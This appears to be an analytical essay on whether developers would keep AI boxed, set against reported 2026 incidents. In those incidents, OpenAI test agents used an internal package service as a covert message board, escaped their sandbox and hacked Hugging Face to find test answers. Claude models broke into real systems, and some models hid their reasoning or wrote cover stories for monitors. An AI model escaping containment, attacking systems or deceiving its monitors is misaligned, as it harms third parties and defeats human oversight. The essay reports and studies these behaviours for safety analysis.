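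In this argument, "useless" means "unable to stop other developers", so the argument depends on what other developers do. If all of them kept to proof machines, nobody would need a machine to stop them. Yudkowsky's case against small, tight boxes therefore relies partly on "They won't", whereas the argument about Alice does not. *Relevant limited AI* also calls it an open problem to find a limited AI that is much safer but could still help enough to prevent catastrophe. That is more cautious than *AGI Ruin*, which flatly denies that any AGI output could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check.

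Kraus also raises the possibility that AI systems well short of superintelligence could do useful research on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. Kraus calls this a rather bold claim, and it does seem too sweeping for the whole field. People may be unable to judge a theory of why a superintelligence will stay friendly, but they can judge whether a monitoring program catches misbehaviour that they planted as a test. A system weak enough for a box to hold might do a good deal of work that people can check like this. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much stronger when applied to theories of why a superintelligence will stay friendly, which may be what people need most.

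### What sceptics wrote at the time

The sceptics whom Yudkowsky and Soares recall from "fifteen years ago" would date from about 2010. Karnofsky is the named sceptic closest to that date. He proposed "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, calculating the best options and displaying them but leaving people to act. He thought this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all software could run that way. He also appealed to the conventional wisdom that it was extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before people were very sure it would help.

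This comes close to a forecast of restraint, but not of isolation. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from a boxed AI because a tool has no motives and doesn't need a guard, and Google Maps, his example of a tool, is open to the public. He also accepted that someone might be foolish enough to build AI that acts on its own. By 2012, people who disputed his scepticism had already told him that developers would probably choose such AI to gain power and outrace their rivals. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the answer was security measures to stop people from launching such systems.

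*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an AI that only answers questions as a commonly proposed solution. That supports the book authors' memory of where the idea came from, but proposing a restricted AI isn't the same as predicting that everyone will build one.

Harris describes two more sceptics in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript that MIRI published. Harris says the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson told him he would simply unplug a misbehaving AI or shoot it. The physicist David Deutsch thought that building a system that could destroy us would be so stupid that people were incredibly unlikely to do it. Deutsch's view, if Harris reported it fairly, is a forecast that developers will design AI carefully. It doesn't address whether they would disconnect it.

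These texts confirm that sceptics proposed restrictions and trusted developers to be sensible, but they don't include a named sceptic from around 2010 who wrote that developers would surely keep AI in a box. Such people may well have existed, but the book's account of past events isn't exact. In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that he once played the AI-box game with the other player staking $20 and himself staking nothing, and that the other player paid. In the 2018 conversation, he said instead that he had offered to pay $20 if he lost, which agrees with the messages from 2002.

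### What Yudkowsky said about developers

If Yudkowsky had written "They won't" before companies connected their models, he would deserve credit for a good forecast. His messages from 1998 and 1999 partly forecast this, since he thought isolation would slow developers down and called one version of it unrealistic.

In a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky gave the example, which Bostrom later borrowed, of an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories without first having to escape. But he offered it as something he had thought of, not as a prediction of how laboratories would run their systems.

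His 2012 answer to Karnofsky is better evidence. He took Karnofsky to be arguing that AI would inevitably develop as software that makes suggestions, and he disputed this by pointing out that cars change their fuel mix without the driver's approval and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that requests their input, he argued, but more often than not human advice is too expensive or adds too little. He deserves some credit for this, because companies later built AI agents that act without approval for each step. But his claim was about autonomy, and a system can act on its own without being online, as a car's fuel system can.

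In the 2018 conversation, Harris introduced the box as a necessary way to do the research. He wasn't sure people would be sensible enough to keep an AI off the internet, but said "let's just assume we're not that stupid", and Yudkowsky argued that the box would fail anyway. About half an hour later, Harris asked him whether the scarier problem was that nobody would box the AI at all, because people would be so tempted to make money with it.

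Yudkowsky didn't answer "They won't". He said he knew some of the people who wanted to build such systems, and that those who were "not utter idiots" would no longer deliberately act out a Hollywood plot. He did worry about a feeling in the field, mistaken in his view, that anyone who stayed off the internet, and so couldn't use Amazon's cloud computers or the latest system updates, might as well drop out of the race. He thought it was a much bigger problem that nobody knew how to make a safe AI, however good their intentions were.

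A critic could fairly cite this answer as evidence that Yudkowsky expected some caution from serious developers. It is some of the best such evidence in his own words, and it counts against crediting him with predicting what companies did. But he also said in the same conversation that people would by default ignore the problem until far too late, so he was hardly relying on their caution. His argument that a box would fail didn't depend on developers being cautious, because Harris had already stipulated the box.

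The exchange also casts doubt on Harris's memory. In 2023 he said that people who followed AI safety had always assumed laboratories would build their AI cut off from the internet. Five years earlier, he had doubted that they would and suggested the commercial motive for connecting it. He may have held both views at different times, but he is a weaker example of someone who firmly expected isolation than his 2023 account suggests.

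Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Some of the dangerous AIs it describes have permission to communicate with people, and others break into the internet. He didn't say which arrangement developers would choose. He predicted that five other developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one, and he complained that people who openly disdained safety already led some large laboratories. That is a forecast that somebody will be reckless, which is a weaker claim than that nobody will use a box. He also made fun of the idea of improving public debate by "setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter", which he thought would be cool but wouldn't save the world. He meant this as an example of a plan too weak to help, so it doesn't count as a prediction of the plugins that OpenAI announced nine months later.

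## The sandbox escapes of 2026

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that developers won't keep an AI in a box, leading companies were already running some of their tests in something like one. Since February of that year, Anthropic had been measuring how well its models could break into computers, mostly in environments with no internet connection. Companies run such tests before a release to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it needs. The model gets a sandbox to work in and a target to attack.

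In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nine days apart, that models under test had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations.

### Eleven days online

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May, when the company was training several research models it didn't intend to release. It often trained them in sandboxes with no internet access and no way to talk to other copies. The copies, which OpenAI calls agents, could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They began leaving one another messages there, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet.

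People at OpenAI saw parts of this. In late May, one team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

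The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also got into four accounts on other services. According to The Decoder, they took about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute.

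On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company had caught the intruder with the help of its own AI and had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose system it was. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eleven days after its agents had got back online, and its staff linked them to the break-in the next day. OpenAI then quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

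Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox that summer and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### A door left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic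 told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* calls both cases escapes, which is too strong for the second. Anthropic wrote a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that its models had no need to "hack out" of anything. In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for its own security tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions.

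| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the testers intended | A package service only | No internet | Open internet |
| How the models got online | They broke through the controls | Someone had left a connection open | The testers connected them |
| Who first noticed the harm outside | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in old records | The institute |

Only OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier. Anthropic's case is closer to an exit that nobody had checked, which may be the more common way for a box to fail.

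### Isolated for a test, on sale to the public

In these tests, two of the leading developers had gone to some trouble to keep models offline. So "nobody isolates AI" is false as a general statement, and there is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's "They won't."

The escapes are weak evidence for the forecast that AI would be boxed, however. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, and customers were using it over the internet while OpenAI isolated it for one particular purpose. The isolation was also partial. OpenAI's sandboxes enclose the computer that carries out a model's commands, not the model itself, and some of them allowed limited browsing because the work required it.

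Of the older texts, Bostrom's story about the treacherous turn comes closest to the 2026 escapes, because the researchers in it test an AI in a sandbox before they approve its use. If it is read as a forecast, the story is wrong about the purpose of the tests. Its researchers are checking whether the AI behaves well, while the 2026 tests measured ability, so the developers switched off safeguards that would have made the models refuse.

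Since July, both companies have moved towards stricter isolation. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes. Anthropic now wants security tests to run offline by default, connected only to the model, though it accepts that some may need the internet. These changes follow the advice of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom more than they fulfil anyone's prediction. They apply only to testing, and the companies' products stay online.

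Models in isolation attacked Hugging Face, while the public versions did nothing comparable. The public versions had their safeguards on, so this difference doesn't count against the monotonicity premise.

### From weaker AI to stronger

The models in these incidents were far from superintelligent. The incidents therefore suggest another a fortiori argument, that if these models could get out of a sandbox, a superintelligence could too. The argument from Yudkowsky's 2002 games has the same form, but in those games a human played the AI and a volunteer was the only barrier. OpenAI's case involved a real AI and real security controls.

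In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety similarly calls the incidents warnings about highly capable models. It argues that computer security will take years to become strong enough to contain AI, which is advancing much faster. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who cited the break-ins while warning that companies have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

The step depends on the premise that a stronger AI with the same goals can get through anything a weaker one can. That is hard to deny for a single sandbox, but it is less clear how much it implies about other sandboxes with different guards.

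**Missing safeguards.** OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' models have. It later found that its normal product set-up could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is a strong objection to treating the incident as typical of ChatGPT. It is a weaker objection to the old argument, because that argument already assumes an AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and because testing containment requires a model that is willing to try to escape.

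A hundredfold reduction can also leave some attacks. If one unprotected run in 1,000 ends in an attack and safeguards cut this to one in 100,000, a company should still expect one or two attacks over as many runs as Anthropic reviewed.

Monitoring is part of the box. OpenAI has a system that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. So we can't infer from the incident how a well-guarded sandbox would have done. A superintelligence might be harder to monitor this way, though, because the system works only if a model writes down what it is really doing.

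The escapes also give mixed support to Drexler's old suggestion that AI systems could keep other AI systems in check. Hugging Face's AI helped to catch the intruders, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, one calling the activity "clearly unethical." Another agent had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as permission. Nobody had appointed either agent as a guard, but an AI that guards other AIs would have to resist such messages.

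**A modest sandbox.** OpenAI did not build its sandbox to hold a superintelligence. According to its technical report, the controls balanced security against usefulness, given what the company understood about the threat at the time. McKerchar, writing for the security firm Sophos, called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks that long-established security practice still decides how such cases end. That is probably right for these models, since a fully disconnected machine with the necessary software preinstalled might well have held them.

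The step from weaker to stronger systems therefore supports a narrow conclusion, that a superintelligence would get out of a sandbox like OpenAI's. Line 1 of the argument covers any isolation that developers might use, so it also needs the premise that every box worth building has some weakness a superintelligence could find. The escape lends this premise a little support, because OpenAI's agents got out through the service that the company had left within reach so that they could do their work. OpenAI's first statement (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" in the same sentence that described this opening.

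The people guarding a sandbox are harder to improve than its software. Staff at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in May and let a suspicious run continue in June, although no AI had argued with them or offered them a cure for a disease. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which was wrong. A team guarding something it believed to be a superintelligence would presumably be more careful, but it would also be guarding it for much longer. OpenAI now gives its staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm before they pause the most serious cases. At five actions a minute, an AI takes about 150 actions in that time.

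The escapes did modest damage. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed, on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check how they had found it. Anthropic saw no sign in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents therefore support the claim that a model can escape its box, but they don't show whether an escape would be disastrous.

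The escapes help fill a gap in Vinge's example of the prisoner in the house, which doesn't include a reason for a machine to want to leave. Even without a wish for freedom or any ill will towards people, OpenAI's agents had a reason to leave, because they couldn't finish their task inside the sandbox and the answers seemed to be outside. A superintelligence with a harmless-sounding assignment could have the same reason to get out.

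Stronger models might also be less inclined to break out. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it wasn't. The newest model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite trend, since cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible in its case.

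If the improvement is real, it suggests that people are less likely to build a superintelligence with conflicting goals. It doesn't weaken the claim that a box would fail to hold one, because that claim assumes the same conflicting goals in a more capable system.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By November 2026, the old argument applied to a live proposal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models, which had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. The sources said these models did not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written cover stories to satisfy the people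 monitoring them, which weakens the kind of monitoring that might have caught OpenAI's agents.

One option under debate was to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model as well as its release.

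The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for that reply, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule against releasing it would have made no difference. Internal models also do a great deal of work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding, data generation and agentic tasks. Such a model is far less isolated than a machine in a vault with one guard, because its code may end up in the company's systems and its data may help to train later models.

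If a superintelligence would be dangerous in a sealed room, it would be at least as dangerous in an office where hundreds of people run its code. This argument applies directly here because the people it has to persuade are considering restrictions much looser than a box.

Several reactions to Mills's report treated release as the dangerous step. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the former White House adviser Neera Tanden argued that companies should not release technology they can't control. That is sensible, but it would still let a company run the uncontrolled technology internally. The Frontier Act, a bill that two members of Congress had introduced that summer, would also cover internal use. According to the Center for AI Safety, it would let the government suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that posed an imminent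 catastrophic risk.

Keeping a model internal still keeps criminals from using it, limits how many people depend on it, and makes it easier to switch off. People can go from "it doesn't make the model safe" to "it makes no difference", as they did with boxes, and a company with something to sell has an obvious reason not to correct them. But Anthropic did not argue for release in its reply, and the spokesperson also said the company might hold models back even if that hurt the company.

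A better argument for some openness is that outsiders can notice problems that a developer misses. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said afterwards that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. But the organisations Claude broke into had noticed nothing, so outsiders can't be relied on either. Independent inspectors could also examine an internal model without the company putting it on sale.

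Mills and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* both describe a compromise in which companies keep the models to themselves but offer some of their capabilities through products for business, science and mathematics. This is roughly the old oracle proposal, except that customers pay for access. It should work best in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and an unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A laboratory that asked the same model for a vaccine would, like Alice, have a recipe that works but includes a step it can't explain.
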